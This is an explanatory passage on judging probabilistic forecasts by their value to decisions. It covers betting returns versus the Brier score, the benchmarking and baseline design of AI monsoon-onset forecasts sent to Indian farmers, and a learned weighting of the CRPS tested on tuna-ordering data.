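Applying a fixed betting rule to forecasts of events traded on prediction markets can test whether better scores bring better decisions, whether the forecaster is a person or a language model. But betting returns can rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. One contract pays 1 euro if the event happens, another pays 1 euro if it doesn't, and each costs 50 cents. Two language models forecast many such events, and for each event, each model buys one contract on the side it considers underpriced.

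| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.012 | −10 cents |
| 80% | 0.040 | +10 cents |

The first model is closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the price. The second is badly overconfident, but this does no harm because it buys only one contract. If it staked more when its forecasts were more confident, its overconfidence could be expensive.

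The price plays the same role here as the cost-loss ratio does for a grower, so a reversal like this is unsurprising. Betting returns also measure how much a forecaster adds to the information already in the market price, which the Brier score does not. A model that copies every price earns nothing, even though its Brier score equals the market's and may be excellent.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

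Farmers also know something before a forecast arrives. In India, many decide when to plant by judging whether the monsoon rains have really begun. If they plant after an early burst of rain and a long dry spell follows, the crop may fail. In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts, based partly on AI weather models, of when the rains would start locally.

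To choose the models, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared six AI models with ECMWF's physics-based one. They started forecasts twice a week from May instead of a set number of days before a known onset, so the models could raise false alarms, as they could in real use. They measured the average error in days and counted both missed onsets and false alarms. A false alarm could lead a farmer to plant much too early.

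Most models beat the historical average date up to 15 days ahead, but no model was best on all measures and in all regions. Over lead times of up to 30 days, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physics and machine learning, but was worse at distinguishing likely onset periods from unlikely ones. FuXi, a Chinese AI model, was competitive on other measures, but in some summers it predicted no onset. GraphCast, which had led the worldwide comparison of single-valued forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind, did worse than the historical average in both average error and false alarms for onsets 16 to 30 days ahead.

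Masiwal and colleagues excluded FuXi because it missed onsets and GraphCast because it was weak at long lead times. GenCast had done well, but they excluded it because it was too slow to test on many past years. That left NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS. The choice depended on practical limits as well as on the farmers' decision, so a ranking by one standard score would not have produced it.

In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) then asked what baseline the forecasts would have to beat. The usual one is the historical distribution of onset dates, which stays the same all season. But a farmer who has seen no monsoon by late June can rule out the earlier dates. For a region around 18°N, the historical distribution gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June, and implies that the monsoon has yet to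 arrive by that date in only about 21% of years. If it has not arrived by then, the chance of onset that week is 0.09/0.21, or about 42%.

This stricter baseline changed which forecasts were fit to send. The AI models on their own did not reliably beat it more than a week ahead, and NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined both models' rainfall forecasts with the farmers' baseline, using a statistical model whose weights for each source vary with lead time. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combination's Brier score one week ahead was about 25% better than that of the fixed historical distribution but only about 15% better than that of the farmers' baseline, and these figures suggest that nearly half of the apparent improvement came from knowledge farmers already had.

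The 2025 season was a demanding test because the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Forecasts that Aitken and colleagues archived at the time had a Brier score about 20% better than that of the fixed historical distribution, which did poorly that year.

They sent probabilities so each farmer could apply his own threshold, as the two fruit growers did. A farmer with a secure income from another job, for example, might accept a 30% chance of a false start.

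Differences between farmers also make it hard to measure whether the forecasts helped. Suppose ordinary seeds yield 100 sacks in a normal season and 10 in a dry one, while drought-tolerant seeds yield 80 and 60. If a forecaster puts the chance of a dry season at 20%, ordinary seeds have the higher expected yield, 82 sacks against 76. A farmer who needs 50 sacks to feed his family would still be wise to plant the tolerant ones. In the four years out of five when the season is normal, someone comparing harvests would conclude that the forecast had reduced his harvest by 20 sacks.

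Aitken and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions, which also requires a smaller sample than measuring yields or incomes. Because a misleading forecast can change decisions too, this works only if farmers understand the forecast correctly and the forecast is calibrated and improves on what they already know. Earlier research had found that farmers change their plans after receiving onset forecasts, which was one reason for forecasting onset. The accuracy figures for 2025 don't show how many of the 38 million farmers changed their plans, or whether they were better off.

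### Simulated costs, real prices and live use

Raeth and Ludwig simulated costs, so they could compare the same two forecasts for many kinds of user and see exactly where the ranking changed. Of these designs, theirs gives the cleanest comparison, but it depends on costs that nobody has measured. Gerding and colleagues' allocation score for hospital supplies has a similar weakness because it counts every unmet need equally.

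Market prices make that assumption unnecessary for users whose gains and losses are market transactions, so the battery study is stronger evidence about financial outcomes than the frost study. But it covers a narrower group of users, since most people who protect crops or plan hospital wards do not trade their outcomes on an exchange.

Live use includes factors that the other two kinds of test leave out, such as whether people read the forecast, understand it and can act on it. These factors matter a lot, as M6 showed when many teams did not follow even their own forecasts. But live use makes it harder to compare forecasts. The Indian farmers received one combined forecast, so nobody can observe what they would have done with another. Sending different forecasts to randomly chosen villages would allow a direct comparison, but it would be hard to justify giving some farmers a forecast that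 the organisers believed to be worse.

### Learning the score from results

An organisation with records of how its past decisions turned out might use them to find a suitable score. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, propose a way to do this when running the full decision process for every new forecast would be slow or expensive.

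The method applies an increasing function ν, learned by a neural network, to both the forecast's simulated values and the outcome before calculating the CRPS. This is the same as a threshold-weighted CRPS whose weight at each value is the slope of ν, so differences between forecast and outcome count for more where ν is steep. The network then multiplies the score by one constant and adds another to put it on the same scale as the user's profits or losses. It adjusts ν and both constants until the scores match past profits or losses as closely as possible.

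Shahroudi and colleagues proved which changes of this kind keep a strictly proper score strictly proper. The function ν must give every outcome a different value and cover the whole range, and the final step may only multiply by a positive constant and add a constant. The learned score can therefore give more weight to what matters to the user without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs.

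In a test with artificial data, where the correct weights were known, the method recovered them almost exactly. A more realistic test used records of tuna prices and demand to simulate a distribution centre that had to choose its monthly tuna order before demand was known. Shahroudi and colleagues measured agreement between scores and profits with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

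| Agreement with profit on new data | Ordinary CRPS | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| First set of data | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| Second set of data | 0.51 | 0.79 |

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the learned score would pick the most profitable forecaster. The rankings compare individual test cases, and a month's profit depends on demand as well as on the forecast. In a month of high demand, the centre may earn a lot even with a poor forecast. A score can therefore agree with profit partly because it reflects demand.

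The tuna decision also has a simpler solution because it has the same form as the umbrella decision. The centre should order the quantile of demand at level (p − c)/(p + h), where p is the selling price, c the purchase price and h the cost of storing a leftover tonne. The quantile score at that level measures the centre's loss exactly. A weight on thresholds can't reproduce this score, because it changes which amounts of demand count most, but the weighted score still evaluates the whole distribution at each amount. When costs are known, as they were here, it is better to derive the score from them.

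Learning the weights is more promising when the decision process is too complicated for a formula but is well recorded. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the learned weights may fail on new cases if the record is unrepresentative. For example, an organisation that has never experienced a severe frost has no results from which a network could learn how much one would cost.
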